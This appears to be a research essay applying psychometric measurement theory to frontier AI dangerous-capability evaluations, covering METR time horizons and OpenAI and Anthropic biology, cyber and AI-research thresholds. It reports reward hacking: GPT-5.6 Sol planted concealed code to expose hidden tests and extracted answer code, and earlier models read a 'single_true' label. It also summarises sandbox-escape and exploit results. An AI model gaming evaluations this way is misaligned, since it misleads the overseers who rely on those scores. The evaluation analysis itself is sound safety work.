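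Many tasks come in families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Kwa and colleagues compare their formula with the two-parameter model, replacing ability with the logarithm of the horizon and difficulty with the logarithm of human time. The slope varies by AI model instead of by task, which requires many fewer parameters when there are far more tasks than models. Each model's horizon also depends only on its own answers. But without a discrimination parameter for each task, the formula has no item information functions, so a test maker cannot use it to tell which of two eight-hour tasks better separates models on either side of a cut.

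Because each model has its own slope, the order of two models can depend on the success rate used to define the horizon. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of four hours and β = 0.6, and another has a 50% horizon of three hours and β = 1. Their 80% horizons are 24 and 45 minutes, so a cut on the 50% scale and a cut on the 80% scale could rank them in opposite orders. This can't happen in the two-parameter model, where the abler examinee has the better chance on every item.

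Separate slopes may be unnecessary. METR (2026) reported in March that predictions for task families left out of the fit were best when all the models shared a single slope. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, got the same result with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. With a shared slope, the method becomes Rasch's model with the difficulties fixed in advance.

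Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. They modeled each task's difficulty as a combination of a smooth function of its length, an effect of its family and a deviation specific to the task. The function was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

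### The scale is most precise around two hours

METR computes its intervals by resampling. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The spread of the results estimates how much a horizon would vary if METR had drawn different tasks. The binomial formula similarly treats a test as a random draw from a pool.

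Most of the table comes from the January release of Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite (METR, 2026). The last row comes from METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors on a logarithmic scale, so the conditional standard error is the log of the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound, divided by 3.92. The last column gives this standard error in doublings of task length.

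| AI model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper bound / lower bound | Standard error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 4.3 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32–106 min | 3.3 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 min | 58–170 min | 2.9 | 0.40 |
| o3 | 121 min | 74–201 min | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 4.1 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 4.3 | 0.54 |
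| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h | 5–40 h | 8.0 | 0.77 |

Precision is best for models with horizons of one and a half to two hours, where there are plenty of tasks on both sides. GPT-4 is close to a gap in the suite between a set of tasks that take people under a minute and the other tasks, most of which take more than four. It is also near the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, so its wide interval in minutes probably corresponds to a smaller range of ability than an interval with the same ratio of upper to lower bound does for Claude Opus 4.5.

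At long horizons, the intervals also become lopsided. The upper bound for o3 is 1.7 times its estimated horizon, which is 1.6 times the lower bound. For GPT-5.6 Sol, these ratios are 3.5 and 2.3. To show that a model is below a cut, a developer has to rely on the upper bound, which is the less certain of the two.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in comparisons between models than the intervals suggest. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy, every model's estimated horizon rises, so most of the error cancels when models are compared. It does not cancel when judging whether one model has passed a fixed length such as 20 hours.

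The January release shows how much the placement of tasks matters. METR increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio of the upper to the lower bound fell from 11.5 to 4.3, so a third more tasks gave nearly three times the information. METR also changed its testing software, but on the old tasks the new software gave almost the same wide interval as the old software. The ratio hardly changed for GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It did not improve for GPT-5 either, perhaps because that model's estimated horizon rose by 55%, towards the end of the scale where tasks are scarcer.

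### Why long horizons depend on the slope

Once most of the tasks are shorter than a model's horizon, METR has to extrapolate. Suppose a model passes 70% of eight-hour tasks. If each doubling of task length lowers the model's log-odds of success by 0.6, its horizon is 21 hours. If each doubling lowers them by 0.4, it is 35 hours. METR estimates this slope from the whole suite, including tasks that take a person a few seconds.

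A modelling mistake showed this dependence. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation included a regularization penalty on β² that made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a curve that is too shallow crosses 50% at too long a task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with smaller changes for earlier ones. The January figures in the table still contain the mistake.

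Failures on easy tasks can have a similar effect. As an experiment, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had only improved. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few real ones make the fitted curve shallower, and removing them makes it steeper. METR also tried a curve with a cap of 99.5% on the chance of passing, like Magis's fourth parameter, along with ten other alternatives to its usual curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable choices gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

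### Errors in the length of a task

The intervals are calculated as if the length of each task were known, but many of the lengths are estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that only 96 of the 162 tasks longer than a minute have measured human times, including only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR compared repeated attempts at the same task, and compared early estimates with later measurements. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. The tasks that seem longest therefore probably include many whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models.

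To estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths, METR added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers the adjustment very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Kwa and colleagues use only successful attempts to estimate how long people take, and on many long tasks fewer than half of the attempts succeed. They thought this might make them underestimate the length of the longer tasks, since the people who gave up might have needed more time. Nobody has measured the two biases together, so the direction of the net error is unclear.

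A handful of tasks can also change a strong model's estimated horizon substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the RE-Bench tasks are removed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of these tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

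Broken tasks lower the measured horizon. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it found seven tasks that the model had failed for spurious reasons, such as ambiguous instructions. Dropping them raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

METR found that most of these choices leave the horizon within its published interval, and it still regards task selection as the largest source of error. Even so, one of the original paper's main authors wrote in METR (2026), a note on the method's limitations, that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

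### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, a scoring rule could change the result more than any of these errors. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it put concealed code in its trial submissions to expose information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
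|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Left out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Passes | more than 270 h | not given |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same change of rule had moved the horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out Sol's cheating attempts removed all the data on several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model at that level. The remaining data put almost no upper limit on the horizon.

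Scoring the attempts as failures seems the best of the three rules, because a model that reads the answer has not shown that it can do the work. But Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly, in which case the estimate of 11.3 hours is too low.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, citing other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. It therefore based this conclusion mainly on evidence from outside the suite.

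### How long a horizon would worry METR

In METR's November 2025 report, the level of concern was somewhere above a time horizon of 20 hours. METR considered two dangers: AI systems that speed up AI research more than tenfold, and AI systems that acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help. It projected how far OpenAI's models might advance in six months and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To allow for other ways of making the projection, it used an upper bound of 20 hours, which it still considered too low for catastrophic risk from either danger.

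METR set the threshold that high because it had found that AI agents do better on benchmarks than in messier real settings. It therefore treated a horizon as a rough upper bound on practical ability. A model with a 20-hour horizon would also still fail half of 20-hour tasks.

The suite was good enough to apply this standard to the January models. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 12 hours, well below 20. Under the standard rule, the upper bound for GPT-5.6 Sol was 40 hours, so its interval did not rule out a time horizon of 20 hours or more.

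METR's longest tasks fall in this range. None is longer than 30 hours, and in November METR said it had very few longer than 20 hours. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October 2026 that the chart ends with that model.

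METR has tried a few longer tasks that people score by hand. Two of these, a program for stargazers and a text adventure game, were each estimated by METR to take more than 20 hours. Two versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made a combined five attempts at each task, and all ten attempts failed. Attempts at the same task are not independent, so these failures are weaker evidence of a shorter horizon than failures on ten different tasks would be. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks close to its own horizon. At that rate, a model with a horizon as long as these two tasks would fail every attempt at both about one time in nine.

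A rough calculation shows how quickly precision falls beyond the longest tasks. It assumes that the 162 tasks longer than a minute are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale up to 30 hours, or 15 per doubling of task length. It also assumes that each doubling lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6 and that each task counts as one independent attempt. The table gives the predicted ratio of the upper to the lower 95% bound, first with a slope known in advance and then with a slope fitted to the model's own answers.

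| True horizon | Ratio, slope known | Ratio, slope fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 16 h | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 40 h | 3.9 | 10 |

The figure for two hours is close to the 2.7 that METR found for o3. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation with a fitted slope gives 3.0 and 3.7, but the actual ratios are 4.3 and 8.0. The real suite is therefore less precise for long horizons than this idealised one, so the figures for 16 and 40 hours are probably optimistic.

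Most of the loss of precision at 40 hours comes from estimating the slope with no tasks longer than the horizon. Fitting one slope to all models would avoid much of that loss without new tasks. But METR can check whether the models share a slope only at lengths where it has tasks, so the narrower interval would depend on an untested assumption about the part of the scale that matters for the decision.

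The alternative is to write longer tasks. In the same calculation, adding 30 tasks spread between 30 and 120 hours reduces the ratio at a 40-hour horizon from 10 to 3.5. Those tasks would take a person about 65 hours on average, so timing four people on each would take about 7,800 hours, three times the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind the original paper. A commenter on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* who says he is an author of that paper wrote that the team had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated and said that measuring stronger models would require longer tasks.

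## Whether dangerous-capability suites are precise at their thresholds

METR can at least place its tasks on a scale, because each one has a length in human working time. Most dangerous-capability suites have no such scale. The developer gets a percentage of tasks passed, or some other score, and has to decide whether that score puts the model above or below a threshold defined only in words.

### Four ways to miss a threshold

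A suite can have plenty of tasks but too few near the threshold. The model then gets a middling score, which looks fine, but most of the tasks provide little information about whether it is above the threshold. In the earlier comparison of 40-item tests, spreading the items over eight logits halved the information at the cut.

If all the tasks are too easy, a model at the threshold passes nearly everything, and so does a much stronger one. The suite is then saturated, and a near-perfect score can show that a model is above a low threshold, but not that it is below a higher one.

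If all the tasks are too hard, models on both sides of the threshold fail nearly everything, so a score of zero can easily give false reassurance. A model with a 35% chance of passing each of seven tasks would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

A suite can also measure ability precisely while nobody knows where the threshold is on its scale. Suppose the standard error is 0.1 logits, but the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 2. A model at 1 might be well above or well below it, and adding tasks would not show which. The other three faults call for better-placed tasks, but fixing this one requires evidence about what a model with a given score can do outside the suite.

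### Locating a threshold worded as "uplift"

Biological thresholds are often about uplift, the difference between what people achieve with a model and what they achieve without it. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it can give "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known severe threats. A suite that the model takes alone does not measure uplift, so a developer needs a way to relate its scores to uplift.

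The most direct way to set the cut score is to run a trial. Researchers would give half of a group of novices access to the model, have both halves do the same harmless laboratory work, and compare how well they do. They would repeat this with models of different measured ability, plot the gain from access against ability, and put the cut where the gain becomes unacceptable.

Uplift trials are expensive and imprecise. Suppose 50 novices work with the model and 50 without it, and the true success rates are 25% and 10%. The measured difference would have a standard error of 7.5 points, half the 15-point effect. If uplift grew by 10 points per logit of ability, the trial would locate the cut with a standard error of about 0.75 logits.

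A cheaper way to set the cut is to give experts the same suite as the model and use a chosen expert score. OpenAI does this for High capability, on the hypothesis that a main bottleneck for novices is learning laboratory skills, especially unwritten knowledge and how to troubleshoot failed experiments. For three of its four suites, the cut is roughly the 80th-percentile expert's score. For the fourth, it is the score earned by giving the experts' most common answer to each question, which is a higher standard than a typical expert's score.

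This shows where experts score on the suite, but not which score corresponds to uplift. A model that outscores most virologists on troubleshooting questions could probably give a novice good advice, but the novice still has to carry it out. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

The expert score is also an estimate. On the virology suite, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and the 78th percentile was 30.8%. If their scores were normally distributed, the standard deviation was about 11 points, so the 78th percentile has a standard error of about 2.6 points. With 12 experts whose scores varied as much, the 80th percentile would have a standard error of 4.6 points. Adding questions would not reduce this error much, because it comes mainly from the choice of experts.

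When nobody can run a trial or a baseline, a panel of experts could set the cut by estimating how often a model exactly at the threshold would pass each item. The sum of those estimates is the raw cut score, and the test characteristic curve converts it to a cut on the ability scale. The experts have to picture such a model, which is hard when none has existed.

### Biology and chemistry

The table shows OpenAI's four suites for High capability. The standard error comes from the binomial formula, which assumes independent items. OpenAI gives two scores for Astra because the model refuses some dual-use questions that it may be able to answer. The second score counts every refusal as correct, and OpenAI treats it as an upper bound.

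| Suite | Items | Indicative threshold | Standard error at the threshold (points) | Astra, as scored | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 2.6 | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 4.8 | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 5.2 | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 3.9 | 48.4% | 63.5% |

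These suites are fairly precise at their thresholds. None of the thresholds is close to 0% or 100%, and Astra's score on the virology suite is far from the threshold however refusals are scored.

On the tacit-knowledge suite, whether the model scores above or below the cut depends on how refusals are counted. The two ways of counting them give scores that differ by 16 questions out of 60, one about three standard errors below the cut and the other about two above it. A suite ten times as long would have the same problem. METR faced a similar choice when deciding how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

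TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols. If answers about the same protocol have a correlation of 0.5 among equally able models, the standard error rises from 3.9 to about 5.4 points. Adding the uncertainty from a baseline of 12 experts, with the spread assumed above, raises it to about 7. Astra's unadjusted lead of 12 points over the cut is then 1.7 standard errors, rather than the 3.1 calculated from the table.

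Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of the four suites when refusals were counted as correct, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge suite and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated or nearly so, and is considering retiring them. That is odd for TroubleshootingBench, where Astra's adjusted score is only 63%. One possible explanation is that many of the remaining questions have faulty or disputed answers, which would put the real ceiling well below 100%.

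Losing these suites matters little for the High decision, since models near the frontier are already above that cut. OpenAI must still decide whether a model is at the Critical level, which it reaches if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI tests one suspected bottleneck, biological design, with four prediction problems that have known experimental answers. The table shows Astra's best result on each problem, including results from a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI uses where it has trained the released model to refuse.

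| Problem | Measure | Indicative threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Effect of mutations on the human protein SHP2 | Share of variance explained | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | Prediction error, lower is better | 9.40 | 12.58 |

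Astra missed all four thresholds. None of the problems is saturated, and on the first and third Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529 and 0.43.

Astra comes closest to the threshold on the AAV problem. It had to rank 1,100 virus variants, so the correlation has a standard error of only about 0.02, and Astra falls short by more than three standard errors. But all 1,100 variants come from one design problem, so the estimate is precise only for AAV. As a measure of biological design more broadly, the suite in effect has four items.

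The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI calls them preliminary, says three were "difficult" to set, and based those three partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. If the experts' answers had a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, their average would have a standard error of 0.04, twice the sampling error on the AAV problem.

A score of zero can reveal little about what a model knows. In one retired suite, the model had to find the one protein out of five that binds to a target, without knowing that only one did. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0.0%, though naming one protein at random would be right 20% of the time. These below-chance scores probably reflect how the models answered, such as by naming several proteins, more than what they knew. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of the model had inferred the number of binders from a label in the test environment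 that contained "single_true".

Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with making non-novel weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in that model. In June, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the card for an earlier generation that included Mythos 5, had called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

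A list of disqualifying weaknesses works like a set of separate cut scores, where failing any one keeps the model below the threshold. This suits a capability that needs several skills at once, but each weakness needs enough evidence of its own, and a single new training method could remove several weaknesses at once.

Comparing each model with the one before it can also hide a large cumulative gain. If every release is 0.3 logits more able than the last, each step looks modest, but five releases add 1.5 logits. Even precise comparisons between models can leave the distance to the threshold unknown. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research.

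### Cybersecurity

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, set out in the first section, concerns unaided attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI had used its internal hacking challenges and CVE-Bench to assess High capability, but retired both suites because models had saturated them.

ExploitBench, one of the replacements, was already saturated when OpenAI reported it. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort.

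Some of that may come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but recalled another from a different year and broke in through that, which made the task easier than its designers intended. OpenAI built a new version with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends, and Astra still produced working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI published results for both models on most of the other suites. The first and third rows in the table come from suites OpenAI ran. The other rows come from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently.

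| Suite | Tasks | Passed by GPT-5.6 Sol | Passed by Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering), best of four attempts | 262 | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks), passed at least once | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Sandbox Bench (escaping from restricted software) | 22 | 1 | 10 |
| FrontierCyber (real software and hardware) | 226 | 34 | 86 |
| FrontierCyber, "Elite" tasks only | 7 | 0 | 0 |

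Scoring each task by the best of several attempts makes every task easier, so a suite saturates sooner. If the four attempts at an SRE-Bench task were independent and all tasks were equally hard, a score of 99.2% would correspond to a 70% success rate on a single attempt, and Sol's 68.7% to 25%. Real attempts are correlated, so the single-attempt rates are probably higher.

The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* gives a more extreme case from an earlier Anthropic model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on the hacking suite Cybench when a task counted as passed if any of 30 attempts succeeded. Under that rule, a model with a 15% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass a task more than 99% of the time. The rule is still sensible when an attacker could also keep trying, but the suite then needs harder tasks.

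According to the same post, Anthropic had set no formal cyber threshold and wrote in that model's card that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". By September 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its card, and that it saw no indication that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. The strength of the second finding depends on how well the tests would reveal such capabilities in a model that had them.

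The difficulty of FrontierCyber's tasks suits Astra, which passed 38% of them. But the Critical threshold concerns hardened targets, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. If the Elite tasks are closest to the threshold, only 7 of the 226 tasks bear on it directly. Those 7 were too hard for both models, so they do not distinguish one model from the other.

### A rough information function for Sandbox Bench

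OpenAI's system card reports scores for its cyber suites but not the difficulty or discrimination of their tasks. For Sandbox Bench, it also gives results by type of target, which is enough to estimate a rough test information function. Astra broke out of four of the five runtimes (programs that run other code), five of the fourteen file parsers, and one of the three proxies that control network traffic.

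Suppose every task has a discrimination (a) of 1, tasks of the same type are equally hard, and Astra's ability is set to 0. Astra's 80% pass rate on the runtimes gives them a difficulty of −1.39, since ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. By the same calculation, the parsers have a difficulty of 0.59 and the proxies 0.69. Sol passed one task in total, so its estimated ability is −3.3, where the expected score is 1.

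| Ability relative to Astra (logits) | Expected tasks passed | Information | Standard error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.3 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| 0 (Astra) | 10.0 | 4.7 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 2.9 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 1.34 |

The suite's information peaks at 4.8 units, slightly above Astra's level. To keep wrong decisions below 5% for a model half a logit from the cut, a test needs 10.8 units at the cut, more than twice as much. The suite's 22 tasks could support a threshold decision only for models a logit or more from the cut.

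Even this is optimistic. If the five parsers that Astra broke were trivial for it and the other nine impossible, the parsers would give almost no information at Astra's level, though the score would be the same. Checking for this requires results for each task from several models. The sketch also cannot be used to locate the Critical threshold, because nobody has worked out how many of these 22 tasks a model at that threshold would pass.

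### What decided the Critical finding

OpenAI combined its benchmarks with attacks supervised by its experts. Astra received a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and could run up to 64 sub-agents. The experts watched for safety and checked the results but could not give the model ideas. Astra built a working chain of exploits against a widely used browser in 29 hours, though the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system, it found several unknown flaws and gained higher privileges within 12 hours.

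These tasks largely avoid the problem of location, because they are examples of what the threshold describes, but they are a weak statistical test. On two independent tasks at the cut, with a = 1, a model half a logit above the cut is only 2.7 times as likely to pass both as a model half a logit below it. The earlier sequential test, with error rates of 1% and 10%, required five more passes than fails. The threshold also specifies "many" systems, while these tasks cover two targets, and Irregular's results are evidence in the opposite direction.

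OpenAI's decision still seems reasonable. Calling a model Critical too early causes delay and some lost usefulness, while calling it too late could mean releasing it without the necessary safeguards. Because the second error could be much worse, a developer should require less evidence to treat a model as above the threshold than to treat it as below, as OpenAI had already done in August.

### A single attack with 32 steps

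The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a cyber range, a simulated network that takes 32 steps to attack in full. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a version saved later in its development completed it in 6 of 10.

With only ten attempts, a gap at least this large in favour of the later version would appear about 18% of the time even if the two versions were equally able. The attempts also all use one network, so at the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier for repeated attempts, they give only about as much information as 1.8 attempts at different tasks.

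Results on this range are more informative about some thresholds than others. If a threshold only requires that a model can complete such an attack, a single success on this network is enough. If it requires success 10% of the time, a model exactly at the threshold would finish at least three of ten attempts about 7% of the time, so Mythos Preview's result is fairly good evidence that its success rate on this range is above 10%. A threshold about hardened targets in general also requires evidence of how this network compares with them.

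A long chain of steps also makes the completion rate sensitive to small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, raising the chance of passing each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

Evaluators can also record how many steps a model completed. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), written by practitioners at the security company Pattern Labs, recommends these checkpoints because they yield more information than a pass or fail. How much more information they yield depends on the model's level. The table uses the same simplified chain, with information measured on an ability scale where each step has a = 1.

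| Chance of passing each step | Chance of finishing | Information from pass or fail | Information from steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 96.3% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 98.4% | 60% | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Checkpoints supply nearly all the information about a weak model, which almost never finishes, but they add little once a model finishes about a third of the time or more. Partial scores are therefore useful for tracking a model's progress while it is still far from a threshold. If the threshold is defined by completing whole attacks, adding more ranges would improve precision there much more than scoring one range more finely.

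### AI research

Thresholds for AI research usually concern the speed of a whole organisation. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers. It also judged that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

No suite of separate tasks directly measures the pace of research. If debugging takes a fifth of researchers' time, a model that did all of it instantly would speed up the work by a factor of 1.25. To double the pace, AI would have to save half of the total time, after subtracting the time people spend checking its results. A model could therefore get a perfect score on debugging tasks long before it reached the threshold, and how the score relates to the threshold depends on how researchers spend their time.

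OpenAI's suite for this area includes 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41), which OpenAI reports is below its indicative threshold for High capability. A model with a true success rate of 88% would score that low or lower about 5% of the time. So if the threshold is much below 88%, 41 tasks are too few to be confident that Astra is under it.

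The other tasks in the suite are not graded pass or fail. They include writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware and shortening the training of a small language model. On the training task, a score of 100% would mean cutting the time to zero, which is practically impossible. The best human solution scores 72.38%. That result is a reference point for other scores, but it measures what people have achieved on one small problem, not how much faster a laboratory would run.

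OpenAI replaced an earlier suite because models were saturating one of its tests, Monorepo-Bench, and because another, OPQA, contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. Such problems lower every model's score, so a strong model can appear to have more room to improve than it does. OpenAI describes MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 machine-learning competitions in the current suite, as closer to saturation than its predecessor but more informative. This is possible because a test's information depends on how difficult its tasks are and how well they discriminate between stronger and weaker models, as well as on the average score.

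Anthropic has relied more on judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations were saturated and that its finding for Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. An advantage of a survey over a suite of tasks is that staff can be asked about the threshold directly. But even if all 16 had given the same answer, as many as 17% of the staff could plausibly have disagreed, and colleagues who use the same model for the same work may share the same mistakes.

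Little had changed for a later model. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that the autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was relying on impressions. He still accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5 was about as capable as models it had already judged to be below the thresholds.

External testing was also small. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. It said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic fairly described the findings as consistent with its own, but a test designed for a different question cannot show how close the model is to Anthropic's threshold. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these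 capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

### Aiming at the threshold or following the frontier

Gekker and colleagues advise developers to define the threshold before writing any tasks, and then to test at that level and within a certain margin of it. Designers should be able to say how each task's difficulty relates to the threshold, and should work out every way of passing the task to make sure that none is easier than the intended one. Astra's use of a remembered flaw in ExploitBench is the kind of easier route this check is meant to find.

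This agrees with the psychometric rule to place items at the cut and spread them only as far as the cut is uncertain. Gekker and colleagues do not say how wide the margin should be, but the earlier calculations for a misplaced cut suggest that it should depend on how far off the threshold could be. A threshold worded as uplift could probably be off by more than a logit, so its suite has to be broad.

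They also recommend including some tasks below the threshold to track progress. These tasks take effort away from measurement at the cut, which is the tradeoff of breadth discussed earlier, but an early warning may justify them when developers need months to build safeguards. They also address where the threshold lies, requiring that experts be able to agree from the results whether a model has crossed it. Any disagreement about what the threshold means should come out during design. The article draws on practice, reports no experiments, and lists testing the guidelines as future work.

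Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, start from the best current models instead. In their economic model of benchmarks, the validity of a benchmark is a weighted sum of the discriminating power of its items, and each item contributes

φ(difficulty − c) × (1 − z),

where c is the capability of the frontier models and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the item has leaked into training data or become a target for optimisation. The function φ has a single peak at zero. An item therefore contributes most when its difficulty equals the frontier's capability, and less and less as models improve.

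Without the contamination term, this is close to the item information function with the frontier model's ability in place of θ. Esposito and Zhang measure precision at c, which keeps moving, because they want benchmarks to distinguish competing frontier models. A threshold decision instead needs precision at the cut. Once all the leading models are above the cut, a suite targeted there is less useful for ranking them, but it still shows correctly that they are above it.

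Esposito and Zhang argue that frontier tasks become increasingly expensive because fewer and fewer experts can write them. A suite for a fixed threshold needs tasks of only one difficulty, so the cost of writing each task stops rising once the tasks are as hard as the threshold requires. Contaminated tasks still have to be replaced, as OpenAI found with ExploitBench. A developer with several thresholds also needs harder tasks when it moves from one threshold to the next, such as from High to Critical, but not for each release. Esposito and Zhang's evidence on cost concerns what specialist evaluators earn, and they assume the shape of φ, so their model explains why benchmarks lose value but doesn't show how fast.

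When frontier models are near a threshold, the same tasks can track the frontier and inform the threshold decision. When they are far from it, a developer can match tasks to the frontier and still make threshold decisions if all the tasks are on one scale. If the tasks' difficulties are known, the developer can use tasks at a model's own level to estimate how far the model is from a cut several logits away.

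To keep the old and new suites on one scale, a developer needs some overlap between them, either by carrying over a few tasks or by running the same models on both. OpenAI reports results for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on several of its new cyber suites, which could form such a link. But a model that passes every task in the old suite has no finite ability estimate on it, so it cannot help align the scales. The overlap therefore has to come before the old suite saturates. A developer that replaces the suite only after it saturates has to locate the threshold again from the beginning.
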